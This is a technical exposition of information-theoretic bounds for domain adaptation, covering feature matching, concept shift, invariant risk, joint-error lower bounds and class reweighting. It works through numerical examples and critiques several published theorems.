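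The table below compares models that match the training distribution exactly, given the features they can use. The concept shift figures come from Federici and colleagues, converted from nats (natural-logarithm units) to bits. The other columns follow from the probabilities above.

| Features | Feature mismatch I(D;Z) | Concept shift I(D;Y\|Z) | Label information lost at test | Latent test error | Total excess test loss |
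|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and digit | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| Colour only | 0 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 2.02 | 2.09 |
| Digit only | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 |

Colour alone and the digit alone both match perfectly between training and test. Matching features from the whole image therefore gives no reason to prefer one over the other, but colour predicts the label better in training, where it is right 85% of the time, compared with 75% for the digit. At test time, colour is right only 10% of the time. Keeping only the digit loses 0.41 bits of information about the test labels, because the test colours are informative to anyone who knows they have been reversed, but this loss is small compared with those of the alternatives.

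The colour-only model also shows how loose Proposition 1 can be. The proposition guarantees only that the two excess losses add up to at least 0.61 bits. The weighted inequality before it is stronger and implies that if the training excess is zero, the test excess must be at least 1.22 bits. The model's actual test excess is 2.02 bits. Both bounds are loose here because they must hold for every model, including one that compromises between the domains, while this model is fitted only to the training data.

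### The target loss of a predictor fitted to the source

For the predictor that is optimal in the source, no inequality is needed. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, give an exact formula for its log loss in the target. Write H_S(Y|z) and H_T(Y|z) for the entropy of the label at the feature value z in each domain. The target loss is the sum of four terms:

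1. the source loss, E_S[H_S(Y|z)]
2. the cost of using the source's label distribution in the target, E_T[KL(p_T(y|z)‖p_S(y|z))]
3. the difference in noise at the same feature values, E_T[H_T(Y|z) − H_S(Y|z)]
4. the change in how common the uncertain feature values are, E_T[H_S(Y|z)] − E_S[H_S(Y|z)]

Wu and colleagues group the second and third terms as conditional label divergence and call the fourth representation covariate shift. The formula is a published lemma and is easy to check. The other entropies cancel, leaving E_T[H_T(Y|z)] and the divergence, whose sum is the target log loss of a predictor that outputs p_S(y|z).

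Without new features, target labels could remove only the loss in the second term. The third and fourth terms can be negative, which can hide that loss in the total. In the white-fur example, the source loss is 0.469 bits. The label in the source is equally uncertain with or without white fur (90% against 10%), so the fourth term is zero even though the features are not matched. The second term is +0.211 bits and the third is −0.211 bits, so the target loss is also 0.469 bits. Comparing the two losses would reveal no problem, but a predictor adjusted to the rarity of polar bears in the target would have a loss of only 0.258 bits.

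The fourth term is the only one that depends on the feature distributions of both the source and the target, so it is the term through which a feature mismatch can add error. Wu and colleagues show that, if the target's features all occur in the source, this term is at most the total variation between the two feature distributions times the largest label entropy at any source feature value. The bound is therefore zero when the features determine every source label, and even a large mismatch then adds no error through this term.

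Without overlap, the formula still holds but is much less useful. Wu and colleagues split off the part of the fourth term that comes from target features absent from the source. That part contains H_S(Y|z) at feature values for which the source has no labels, so it depends on assumptions about those values. Chen and Xia raised this difficulty about concept shift.

The sliding map avoids this difficulty because the features overlap completely. With this map, the source-optimal predictor gives probability 1 to the wrong label for every target example, and the second term is infinite. The best pooled predictor, which assigns probability one half to each label everywhere, has a loss of 1 bit. Wu and colleagues find the same kind of failure in the two-coordinate example of Johansson and colleagues, where both coordinates match but only one predicts the target labels.

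They also change that example so that matching succeeds. If every target point has a first coordinate of 0, that coordinate is constant in the target but spread out in the source, so only the second coordinate, which determines the label, matches. They use this to explain why DANN can transfer from MNIST digits to the same digits on coloured backgrounds, since the shape of the digit is the only useful signal that the two datasets share. Matching works in such cases because no misleading feature also matches.

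According to *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2021), the divergence between the domains' label distributions is no larger given the features than given the inputs, under two conditions. Both domains must contain the same range of inputs, and the features must keep all the information in the inputs about the source labels. When g gives each input a single feature value, all the inputs it merges into one value then have the same label distribution in the source. The target's label distribution at that value is an average over the merged inputs, so its divergence from the source distribution is at most the average divergence for those inputs. The two intervals satisfy the condition on source labels but share no inputs. Training can encourage features that keep the information about source labels, but it cannot make the domains' inputs overlap.

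### How far errors can differ between domains

The log-loss formulas concern particular optimal predictors. A limit on how much the error of any predictor can change between domains depends on both kinds of mismatch.

Take a loss between 0 and 1 and two equally likely domains. Let P_S and P_T be the distributions of the pair (Z,Y) in each, and let M be the even mixture of the two. An average of a quantity between 0 and 1 cannot change by more than the total variation, so

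|ε_T(h) − ε_S(h)| ≤ TV(P_S,P_T)

The mixture lies halfway between the domains, so its total variation from each is half of TV(P_S,P_T). Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that the square of the total variation is at most half the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measured in nats (1 bit is 0.693 nats). Applied to each domain and the mixture, it gives

¼ TV(P_S,P_T)² ≤ ½ KL(P_S‖M)

¼ TV(P_S,P_T)² ≤ ½ KL(P_T‖M)

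The average of KL(P_S‖M) and KL(P_T‖M) is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which for equally likely domains is I(D;Y,Z). Averaging the two lines and taking the square root therefore gives

|ε_T(h) − ε_S(h)| ≤ √( 2·I(D;Y,Z) ) = √( 2·I(D;Z) + 2·I(D;Y|Z) )

The derivation is elementary apart from Pinsker's inequality. If the domains have unequal shares w_S and w_T, the same steps give √( I(D;Y,Z) / (2 w_S w_T) ). The correction matters when target examples are scarce. If they make up 1% of the data, I(D;Y,Z) cannot exceed 0.08 bits even if the domains have nothing in common, so a small value does not show that the domains are similar.

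A mismatch in features can make the error differ between domains. Each domain's error is an average over its own features, and the feature values for which prediction is harder may be more common in one domain than in the other.

The bound has to hold for the worst predictor, and others can have much smaller gaps between source and target error. In the white-fur example, the total mismatch is 0.147 bits (0.102 nats), which limits the gap to 0.45. The rule "always polar bear" comes close to that limit with a gap of 0.40, since its error is 50% in the source and 90% in the target. The rule "polar bear if there is white fur" is wrong 10% of the time in both domains, so it has no gap. A small gap doesn't imply a small error, because a predictor can be equally bad in both domains. When the total mismatch is above 0.72 bits, the bound exceeds 1 and is no longer useful, because two error rates can't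 differ by more than 1.

Because the bound depends on the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a divergence of even a few hundredths of a bit can matter. *Beyond H-Divergence* (Shui, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three values, which are equally likely in the source and have probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 in the target. The divergence is only 0.021 bits, but a predictor that is wrong only on the middle value has an error of 33% in the source and 50% in the target. This gap of 0.167 is just below the bound of 0.169.

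Shui and colleagues also published a similar bound for losses with any range G, and split it using both orders of the chain rule. Their proof leads to G·√(2·JS), which agrees with the result above when G = 1. The theorem in the 2020 text has half that constant, which must be a mistake, because it would limit the gap for the sliding map to 0.59, while the predictor that fits the source perfectly has a gap of 1.

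The bound of Nguyen and colleagues measures the divergence from the target directly to the source, without a mixture:

target loss ≤ source loss + M·√( ½ KL(P_T‖P_S) )

Here M is the largest value the loss can take. Under the square root, the divergence again splits into a part for the features and a part for the labels given the features. In the white-fur example, this version limits the increase in 0–1 loss to 0.43, slightly less than the 0.45 above. But it becomes infinite if some target features never occur in the source, whereas the mixture version cannot exceed 1.18. Log loss has no upper limit, so Nguyen and colleagues suggest applying their bound to it by keeping the predicted probability of every class above a small minimum. With a minimum of about 0.05, M is 3.

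Both versions count every difference between the distributions, even those that the predictors in use could never exploit. Another example from Shui and colleagues places the target on even multiples of a small number and the source on odd multiples. With neighbouring points 0.01 apart from 0 to 1, the domains share no points and their Jensen-Shannon divergence is 1 bit, the maximum. Yet for any threshold, the shares of the two domains below it differ by less than 2 percentage points. Unlike mutual information, the divergence d in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues depends on which predictors are available. However, adversarial training in its usual form reduces the Jensen-Shannon divergence and not d, so Shui and colleagues argue that a theory of such training should use the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

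Mutual information also ignores distance. In the same example, moving the source points onto the target points requires an average shift of only 0.01, but I(D;X) would still be 1 bit if the points were much farther apart. Chen and Xia's bound, which is based on optimal transport, accounts for this distance but requires the loss and the predictor's output to change gradually. It can therefore cover a classifier whose output probability rises smoothly from 0 to 1, but not a threshold rule that jumps between them.

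## Does a shared optimal predictor guarantee equal accuracy?

The same predictor can be optimal in two domains and still make seven times as many mistakes in one as in the other. This can happen even when I(D;Y|Z) = 0, if hard-to-classify feature values are more common in one domain. That condition guarantees a shared optimal predictor only if the domains overlap and the model is flexible enough to represent the best rule.

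### Only where both domains have data

Li and colleagues conclude from I(D;Y|Z) = 0 that the Bayes-optimal predictors are the same in both domains. This is right for feature values that occur in both domains, but the condition requires nothing of the others, because it is an average over feature values:

I(D;Y|Z) = Σ p(z) I(D;Y|Z=z)

If a value of Z occurs only in the target, it identifies the domain, so the label adds no information about the domain and the value contributes zero to I(D;Y|Z). If the domains share no feature values, the invariant-risk condition therefore holds for any labels. In the two-interval example, before any feature map is applied, I(D;Y|X) is 0 and would stay 0 if all the target labels were swapped. A predictor fitted to the source cannot be accurate on both the original and the swapped labels.

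If overlap holds and I(D;Y|Z) = 0, any predictor that is optimal in the source is also optimal in the target. The reverse need not hold, because a predictor can be optimal in the target whatever it predicts at values of Z that occur only in the source.

*Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (Tasche, 2022) formalizes overlap as absolute continuity, which means that any event with positive probability in the target also has positive probability in the source. However, an event that is common in the target can still be so rare in the source that it looks impossible in practice. Johansson and colleagues therefore use a stronger condition, sufficient support, which requires the source density to be at least some fixed positive number wherever target examples occur.

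### The same best prediction from different label distributions

A shared optimal predictor does not imply that I(D;Y|Z) = 0. Under 0–1 loss, the domains only need to agree on which label is more likely, as in the earlier example with 60% polar bears in one domain and 90% in the other.

Under squared loss, two domains need only have the same mean label at each feature value to share an optimal predictor. For labels of 0 and 1, the mean is the probability of label 1, so equal means imply equal label distributions. Other numerical labels can have the same mean but different distributions. Suppose a model counts vehicles, and at some feature value the true count is always 10 in the source but is equally likely to be 0, 10 or 20 in the target. The best prediction under squared loss is 10 in both domains. It is also the best under absolute loss, because the median is 10 in both. But if the domains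 are equally common at that feature value, the count carries 0.46 bits of information about the domain. Predicting 10 is always right in the source but wrong by 6.7 vehicles on average in the target.

### The same rule with unequal errors

Errors can also differ when the label distributions agree exactly. Suppose there are two feature values: a, such as a clear photograph, has label 1 with probability 0.99, and b, such as a blurred one, has label 1 with probability 0.6. These probabilities are the same in both domains, so I(D;Y|Z) = 0. Both values occur in both domains, and the optimal rule under 0–1 loss is to answer 1 every time. If the source is 90% a and the target is 90% b, the errors of this rule are

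source: 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 4.9%

target: 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 36.1%

No predictor that uses these features can do better in the target. The lowest possible log loss is also higher there, at 0.88 bits compared with 0.17 bits in the source. In the formula of Wu and colleagues, this whole difference comes from the change in how often the uncertain feature values occur.

Under invariant risk, the gap for any predictor has a simple form. If e(z) is the probability of a mistake at feature value z, then

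ε_T(h) − ε_S(h) = Σ [p_T(z) − p_S(z)] e(z)

The gap is therefore zero if the feature distributions match or if e(z) is the same for every feature value. Otherwise, it is at most the total variation between the feature distributions times the difference between the largest and smallest e(z). In the example, this bound is 0.8 × 0.39 = 0.312, which equals the gap.

Matching the features as well does not lower the target error. The only way to match them here is to merge a and b into one value. "Always 1" is still the best rule, and its errors are still 4.9% in the source and 36.1% in the target. But the merged value has label 1 with probability 95.1% in the source and 63.9% in the target, so the invariant risk condition fails. Lowering the target error would require additional information that helps classify the blurred photographs.

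### Models that cannot represent the optimal rule

The Bayes-optimal predictor is the best of all possible functions of the features, but training usually searches a smaller family. For instance, the predictor on top of learned features is often a single linear layer. The best member of such a family can differ between domains even when the labelling rule is the same and the domains overlap. In the following example, the feature takes three values, each with a definite label:

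| Feature value | Label | Share of source | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 0 | 10% | 50% |

The rule "1 if z = 2" makes no mistakes in either domain. If the model can use only a single threshold, with 1s on one side and 0s on the other, the best rule in the source is "1 if z is at least 2", which is wrong 10% of the time there and 50% of the time in the target. The best threshold rule in the target is "1 if z is at most 2", which is wrong 10% of the time there and 50% of the time in the source. The best joint error λ* is 0.6 for threshold rules, compared with 0 for unrestricted rules.

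A restricted model gets some examples wrong, and which errors are best to accept depends on how common those examples are. The classical remedy is importance weighting, which multiplies each source example's loss by p_T(z)/p_S(z). In the table, the weights are 1/5, 1 and 5. The weighted source error of each rule then equals its target error, so training would select the rule with the lowest target error. The method requires overlap, and Johansson and colleagues note that its estimates vary widely when the source density is very low at some target points, because a few source examples then receive very large weights.

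If the features match and the invariant risk condition also holds, the total mismatch is zero. Every family of predictors then has the same best members in both domains, and no weighting is needed.

### A bound with a few target labels

Li and colleagues justify pursuing both conditions with a bound for a learner that has n labelled source examples and m labelled target examples. Write w = n/(n+m) for the source's share of the labels. Their Theorem 4.1 concerns a family H of predictors that answer 0 or 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

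ε_T(h) ≤ (1−w) ê_T(h) + w ê_S(h)

+ w [ d(S,T) + min{ E_S|f_S − f_T| , E_T|f_S − f_T| } ]

+ w (ν_S + ν_T) + sampling error

The terms are as follows:

- ê_T(h) and ê_S(h) are the shares of mistakes on the labelled target and source examples.
- d(S,T) is the divergence of Ben-David and colleagues, computed on the features.
- f_S(z) and f_T(z) are the probabilities of label 1 at feature value z in each domain, so the minimum measures how far the label distributions differ.
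- ν_S and ν_T are noise terms. The source one is ν_S = E_S|Y − f_S(Z)|, and the target one has the same form.
- The sampling error is of the order of √( (1/m + 1/n) log(1/δ) + (v/n) log(n/v) + (v/m) log(m/v) ). Here v is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way.

The proof combines two bounds on the target error. The first uses only the target labels and bounds the true error by the observed error plus a sampling error. The second adds the divergence, the difference in label probabilities and the noise to the source error. The theorem takes a weighted average of the two bounds, with weights 1−w and w.

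The final step of the proof loses much of the benefit of this averaging. With 100 target labels and 10,000 source labels, the sampling error of the target labels initially has a weight of about 1%, because the observed target error has that weight. Li and colleagues then replace this weight with 99%. With few target labels, the published bound can therefore exceed 1 even when the previous line of the proof still gives a useful guarantee.

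Li and colleagues describe the minimum as the distance between the optimal classifiers, but it can be positive even when those classifiers are identical under 0–1 loss. For example, it is 0.3 when the label probability is 60% in one domain and 90% in the other. The average over the source also requires values of f_T for source features that never occur in the target. Tasche points out that such an average can be ill-defined even with the usual overlap, whereas the average of the source's label probabilities over the target is well defined.

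The theorem's proof also treats f_T as a member of H, which it may not be. The earlier bound of Zhao and colleagues has the same flaw. The earlier counterexample, in which H contains only "always 0" and "always 1", works here too, because the noise terms are also 0 if the features determine the labels. If the samples are large and 1% of the data come from the target, the theorem would limit the target error of "always 0" to about 10%, but the error is 50%. Replacing d(S,T) with the total variation again repairs the proof.

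### Noise that depends on the features

The noise terms depend on the feature map g, because f_S(z) is the average label given the features. Li and colleagues nevertheless call them constants that depend only on the two domains, and their training method ignores them. If label 1 has probability p at some feature value, the average of |Y − p| there is 2p(1−p). If the labels are balanced and determined by the input, the noise is 0 when g is the identity map, because p is always 0 or 1, and 1/2 when g is constant, because p is always 1/2. Merging feature values can raise the noise but never lower it.

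Li and colleagues present the absence of λ* as an advantage of their bound, because λ* can change arbitrarily as the features change. In the two-interval example, however, their other terms change in the same way:

| Map | λ* | Difference in label probabilities | ν_S + ν_T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Slide | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reflect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bound separates two causes of a high λ*, which is useful for diagnosis. But the constant map and the reflecting map would score equally well under a method that minimises the difference in label probabilities and treats the noise as fixed. Distinguishing them would require the observed errors on labelled data.

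The noise terms remain even when the two domains are identical. Suppose the more likely label has probability 90% at every feature value. The optimal predictor then has an error of 10% in both domains, and each noise term is 0.18. If nearly all the labels come from the source, the bound on the target error is about 46%.

The classification bound in Theorem 4.1 does not need the noise terms ν_S and ν_T. They appear because the proof replaces the error ε_S(h) with E_S|h(Z) − f_S(Z)| and allows for a difference of up to ν_S between the two. But the two are equal when h outputs only 0 or 1. If h(z) = 1, the probability of a mistake is 1 − f_S(z), and if h(z) = 0, it is f_S(z). Both equal |h(z) − f_S(z)|. The noise still affects the bound through the source error, which already includes it.

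Li and colleagues prove a similar bound for regression under absolute loss, with the median label in place of the mean. The noise terms in this bound cannot simply be dropped. In the vehicle example, the features could match and the median could be 10 in both domains, but the error would still be higher in the target domain because the counts vary more there.

### Covering the target instead of matching it

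For the clear and blurred photographs, the classification bound is still loose without the noise terms. With total variation as the divergence, it limits the target error to 0.049 + 0.8, or 84.9%, when the actual error is 36.1%. Johansson and colleagues propose a bound that depends on how well the source covers the target:

ε_T(h) ≤ E_S[ r(Z) loss(Y, h(Z)) ] + L·d_supp + η

The first term is a weighted source error. The weight r(z) is p_T(z)/p_S(z) where the source density is above a chosen threshold, and 1 elsewhere. L is the largest possible loss. The support divergence d_supp is the extra probability that the target gives to feature values where the source density is below the threshold. The last term, η, compares the predictor's loss under the two label distributions, at the feature values of the target:

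η = E_T[ loss under p_T(y|z) − loss under p_S(y|z) ]

In the photograph example, the weights are 1/9 for a and 9 for b. The weighted source error is 0.001 + 0.36 = 36.1%, and the other two terms are zero, so the bound equals the target error. Invariant risk and overlap therefore let a learner predict the drop in accuracy from source labels and unlabelled target examples, but they do not prevent it.

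Johansson and colleagues assume covariate shift in the inputs and call η the excess target information loss. η is zero if g is invertible, but may be positive if g merges inputs with different labels. Only a map that merges inputs can create overlap where the inputs have none, but merging may raise η, which a learner cannot measure without target labels. In the example of the two intervals, d_supp is 1 without a map. Sliding reduces d_supp to 0 but raises η to 1 for the predictor that fits the source perfectly, while reflecting makes both 0.

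Johansson and colleagues suggest training the features so that one can reconstruct the input from them, and conjecture that η is usually smaller for maps that are closer to invertible. But a map need not be close to invertible for η to be small. The reflecting map merges every source input with a target input and still loses no information relevant to the label.

When the source already covers the target, matching the features is unnecessary and can do harm. Johansson and colleagues construct one pair of distributions in which the source covers the whole target and another in which it misses a substantial part. The maximum mean discrepancy, a common measure of distance between samples, is misleadingly smaller for the second pair. The support divergence is 0 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second.

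They then tested this on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The source contained all ten digits, and the target was the same dataset with more and more digits removed. Every kind of target image therefore occurred in the source with the same label, so ordinary source training should work well. They compared this with DANN at several strengths of matching. DANN did worse as they removed more digits, and ordinary source training beat it. Matching the overall distributions forces the features of digits missing from the target to resemble those of digits still there.

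Johansson and colleagues also froze the features that DANN had learned and fitted a new predictor to target labels. This predictor did almost as well as a model trained fully on the target. The features had therefore kept most of the information about the labels, and the failure came mainly from applying the predictor learned on the source to them.

However, overlap in the inputs is not always necessary. In a second test, the target images were digits over colour photographs, and MNIST contains no such images. With all ten digits present, earlier studies had reported accuracies above 55% for training on the source alone and above 80% when unlabelled target images were added. As Johansson and colleagues removed digits from this target, DANN's advantage shrank until DANN did no better than source training.

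### When the invariance is only approximate

A trained model will rarely make I(D;Y|Z) exactly zero. Proposition 3 of Federici and colleagues limits the damage at a single feature value z that occurs in both domains. Write I_z for I(D;Y|Z=z) and q(y|z) for the model's predicted distribution. Then

JS(p_T, q) ≤ ( √( I_z / (2α) ) + √( ½ KL(p_S‖q) ) )²

where all the distributions are those of the label at z. The proof uses the fact that the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence is a distance, so the distance from p_T to q is at most the distance from p_T to p_S plus that from p_S to q. The first of these depends on how much the domains disagree, and the second on how well the model fits the source.

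If the domains are equally common at the feature value with 60% polar bears in the source and 90% in the target, then I_z is 0.09 bits and α is 1/2. For a model that fits the source exactly, the proposition limits the divergence between the model's prediction and the target to 0.09 bits. By Pinsker's inequality, the predicted probability can be wrong by at most 0.36. The actual error is 0.30.

Federici and colleagues define α as the smaller of the two domains' overall shares of the data. This definition is wrong for a single feature value, where α has to be the smaller share among examples with that value. Suppose the domains are equally common overall, but some value z makes up 0.5% of the source and 50% of the target, and its label is always 0 in the source and always 1 in the target. Only about 1% of examples with this value come from the source, so I_z is 0.08 bits. With α = 1/2, the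 proposition would limit the divergence to 0.08 bits for a model that fits the source, but the divergence is actually 1 bit. With the corrected α of about 0.01, the limit is 4 bits, which is valid but uninformative because the divergence can never exceed 1 bit.

A small Jensen-Shannon divergence also does not ensure a small log loss, although Federici and colleagues suggest in their main text that it does. If a model gives probability 0 to a label that occurs 1% of the time, the divergence is 0.005 bits, but the log loss is infinite. The bound on log loss in their appendix applies only to models that give nonzero probability to every label that can occur in the target.

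The example with the rare feature value also shows why a low average mismatch can be misleading. If the domains agree at every other value, I(D;Y|Z) is only 0.02 bits. When the features determine the labels within each domain, the source-optimal predictor makes no mistakes in the source but gets half of the target wrong.

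## Why do matched features cost accuracy when label frequencies differ?

If the features have the same distribution in both domains, any predictor that uses them predicts each label at the same rate in both domains. Suppose that polar bears appear in 50% of source photographs and 90% of target photographs. A perfect predictor would predict "polar bear" for 50% of the source and 90% of the target, which is impossible with matched features. A predictor that predicts "polar bear" half the time is wrong on at least 40% of the target. One that predicts it 70% of the time is wrong on at least 20% of each domain.

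### A floor under the two mismatches

The two orders of the chain rule give the same total, so

I(D;Z) + I(D;Y|Z) = I(D;Y) + I(D;Z|Y)

Mutual information is never negative, so dropping the last term gives

I(D;Y) ≤ I(D;Z) + I(D;Y|Z)

The left side, I(D;Y), measures the difference in label frequencies and does not depend on the features. When it is positive, no features can both match perfectly and have perfectly invariant risk. Perfectly matched features have I(D;Y|Z) of at least I(D;Y), and features with perfectly invariant risk have I(D;Z) of at least I(D;Y).

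In the polar bear example with equally common domains, 70% of all photographs show polar bears, and

I(D;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|D) = 0.881 − ½(1 + 0.469) = 0.147 bits

Li and colleagues call I(D;Y,Z) = 0 an intrinsic objective for domain adaptation, but it cannot be achieved when label frequencies differ between domains. Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, make the same point in terms of distributions: if the pair (Y,Z) had the same distribution in both domains, the label Y would too.

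Missing this objective need not reduce accuracy. Suppose every photograph clearly shows its label, and let Z = Y. Then I(D;Z) is 0.147 bits, I(D;Y|Z) is 0, and a predictor can be right every time. A constant feature swaps these two values but carries no information about the label. In both cases the two mismatches add up to 0.147 bits, the minimum possible, so their sum does not distinguish a perfect representation from a useless one.

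Luo and Ren also show that matching the features overall generally conflicts with matching them within each class. With two labels, the overall feature distribution is a mixture of the two class distributions, weighted by the label frequencies. If each class has the same feature distribution in both domains but the label frequencies differ, the mixtures can match only when the two classes have identical feature distributions, in which case the features carry no information about the label. With three or more labels, there are exceptions. For example, if the feature distribution of class 3 is an even mixture of those of classes 1 and 2, replacing some of class 3 with equal amounts of the other two leaves the overall distribution unchanged. Luo and Ren exclude such cases by assuming that the class distributions are linearly independent.

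### How much matched features can reveal about the label

The floor also limits how informative matched features can be. If I(D;Z) = 0, then

H(Y|Z) = H(Y|D,Z) + I(D;Y|Z) ≥ I(D;Y)

I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z) ≤ H(Y) − I(D;Y)

In the example, matched features can carry at most 0.735 bits of information about the label, whose entropy is 0.881 bits. The same type of bound holds for any number of labels and domains, but it can be loose.

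Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, find the exact maximum for two labels and two domains, assuming that the input determines both the label and the domain. If Δ is the difference in how often label 1 occurs, matched features can carry at most

H(Y) − Δ·H(D)

In the example, this is 0.881 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.481 bits. The lowest possible pooled log loss is therefore 0.4 bits, nearly three times the lower bound of 0.147 bits from the general argument.

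The proof attaches a random number s to each example, chosen so that the feature value z, the number s and the domain together determine the label. The pairs (z,s) have the same distribution in both domains. Since 50% of them have label 1 in the source and 90% in the target, at least 40% have label 0 in the source and label 1 in the target. For these pairs, someone who knows z and s but not the domain is as uncertain about the label as about the domain, and that uncertainty is H(D), or 1 bit. The average uncertainty about the label is therefore at least 0.4 bits, and it is at least as large for someone who knows only z.

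A randomised map can reach this limit by giving each photograph a score between 0 and 1. In the source, it draws scores evenly from 0 to 0.5 for polar bears and from 0.5 to 1 for other animals. In the target, it draws them evenly from 0 to 0.9 for polar bears and from 0.9 to 1 for other animals. The scores are then uniform from 0 to 1 in both domains, and the label for a given score depends on the domain only between 0.5 and 0.9.

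| Rule | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|
| Polar bear if the score is below 0.5 | 0% | 40% |
| Polar bear if the score is below 0.7 | 20% | 20% |
| Polar bear if the score is below 0.9 | 40% | 0% |

A learner with only source labels would choose the first rule. These scores are much more useful than the constant feature, but their total mismatch is larger, at 0.4 bits compared with 0.147. Minimising the two mismatches and ignoring the prediction loss would therefore favour the constant.

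Zhao and colleagues also describe Δ·H(D) as an additional loss when the labels are noisy, but it cannot always be added to the noise. Suppose the input identifies the domain but carries no other information about the label. The lowest log loss is 0.735 bits with the whole input and 0.881 bits with matched features, which carry no information about the label. The extra loss is 0.147 bits, whereas Δ·H(D) is 0.4 bits. I(D;Y) is safer to add, because the earlier formula for the pooled loss adds the disagreement I(D;Y|Z) to the noise.

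When one domain is small, the pooled loss can also be low even if predictions on that domain are poor. If the target makes up 1% of the data, the minimum loss falls to 0.03 bits, but the first rule in the table would still misclassify 40% of the target.

Conversely, features that keep all the information about the label must carry at least I(D;Y) bits about the domain. Zhao and colleagues state this as a separate theorem. One step of their proof misapplies the chain rule, but the result is correct and follows directly from the floor, because I(D;Y|Z) is 0 for such features.

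Zhao and colleagues compare these limits with models trained on 1994 US census data. The models predict whether a person earns at least $50,000, with sex treated as the domain. 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women earn that much. Features independent of sex could carry up to 0.628 bits of information about income, while features that determine income would carry at least 0.037 bits about sex.

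| Features | Information about income | Information about sex |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression score | 0.170 bits | 0.103 bits |
| Neural network | 0.216 bits | 0.092 bits |
| Neural network with adversarial training | 0.202 bits | 0.068 bits |

Adversarial training removed 0.024 bits of information about sex and 0.014 bits about income. All the models are far from the theoretical limits, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that each is suboptimal. But the limits assume that the input determines income, and a census form surely does not determine it, so some of the gap may come from noise that no features could remove.

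Matching features can also limit accuracy when labels are numerical. Suppose images from one traffic camera contain 10 vehicles on average and images from another contain 20, with equally many images from each. If the features match, each feature value is equally common at both cameras. The model makes the same prediction for both cameras at a given feature value, so its mean squared error there is at least a quarter of the squared difference between their average counts at that value. These differences average 10 vehicles across feature values, so the overall mean squared error is at least 25. The root mean squared error is therefore at least 5 vehicles, even if every vehicle is clearly visible. Zhao and colleagues write this minimum mean squared error as ρ²·Var(Y), where ρ is the correlation between the label and the domain.

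### Lower bounds on the joint error

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* gives a lower bound on the sum of the source and target errors. Write JS(Y) for the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two domains' label distributions, and JS(Z) for the same divergence between their feature distributions. The proof has four steps:

1. **Data processing.** The predictions Ŷ = h(Z) depend only on the features, so they cannot carry more information about the domain than the features do. Therefore JS(Ŷ) ≤ JS(Z).
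2. **Triangle inequality.** The square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence is a distance. The distance between the source labels and the target labels is therefore at most the length of a path from the source labels to the source predictions, then to the target predictions, and finally to the target labels.
3. **Error bound.** Within a domain, the divergence between the distributions of labels and predictions is at most their total variation. With two labels, this is the difference between how often label 1 occurs and how often the predictor answers 1. The difference cannot exceed the share of mistakes, so the first and last parts of the path have lengths of at most √ε_S and √ε_T.
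4. **Squaring.** Together, the first three steps give √ε_S + √ε_T ≥ √JS(Y) − √JS(Z). The square of √ε_S + √ε_T is at most 2(ε_S + ε_T).

If JS(Y) is at least JS(Z), it follows that

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ ( √JS(Y) − √JS(Z) )²

With matched features, the bound is half of JS(Y), or 0.073 in the polar bear example. The last step makes the bound looser when the source and target errors are unequal. For a predictor with no source error, the inequality in step 4, before squaring, implies a target error of at least JS(Y), or 0.147.

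Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, extend the bound to any number of classes. Only the third step changes. Each mistake moves an example from its true class to another, so the total variation between the distributions of labels and predictions is still at most the error. The bound also covers CDAN, a variant of DANN whose domain classifier takes the features combined with the predictions as input. It still holds when each domain has its own feature map, as *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* points out.

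Using total variation throughout gives a simpler bound. Total variation also satisfies the triangle inequality and cannot increase under processing, so

TV(Y) ≤ ε_S + TV(Z) + ε_T

ε_S + ε_T ≥ TV(Y) − TV(Z)

where TV(Y) and TV(Z) are the total variations between the domains' label distributions and between their feature distributions. With matched features, the joint error in the example is at least 0.4. The randomised scores reach exactly this value, so the bound cannot be improved for these label frequencies. For perfectly matched features, the simpler bound is always at least twice the published one, because the Jensen-Shannon divergence in bits is never larger than the total variation.

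When features are imperfectly matched, the published bound can be stronger than the simpler one. Suppose label 1 never occurs in the source and makes up 10% of the target, while a yes-or-no feature is positive in 45% of the source and 56% of the target. The total variation between source and target is 0.10 for the labels and 0.11 for the features, so the simpler bound guarantees nothing. The published bound still implies a joint error of at least about 0.009.

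The bounds do not imply the conclusion in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that, when label frequencies differ greatly, reducing the source error and the feature mismatch "will only increase the target error". In the polar bear example, TV(Z) could fall from 1 to 0.4 without forcing any mistakes. Below 0.4, any further reduction raises the minimum joint error by an equal amount. Even then, some predictors with errors above the minimum may still improve in both domains.

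In the two-interval example, the label frequencies and the matched features are the same in both domains, so both bounds are 0, even though the joint error is 1. The bounds depend on how often each label occurs but not on which examples have it.

### Reweighting the classes first

With labelled target examples, as in the setting of Li and colleagues, a learner can remove the difference in label frequencies before matching the features. It can estimate how common each class is from the target labels, then weight the source examples to match those frequencies. In the polar bear example, source polar bears receive a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and other source animals a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The label frequencies then agree, so I(D;Y) is 0 in the weighted data and Z = Y meets both conditions.

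Luo and Ren prove that if the features also have the same distribution within each class, the weighted source and the target have the same joint distribution of features and labels. Any predictor's weighted source error then equals its target error. But reweighting alone does not match the feature distributions within each class, so it would not help in the two-interval example.

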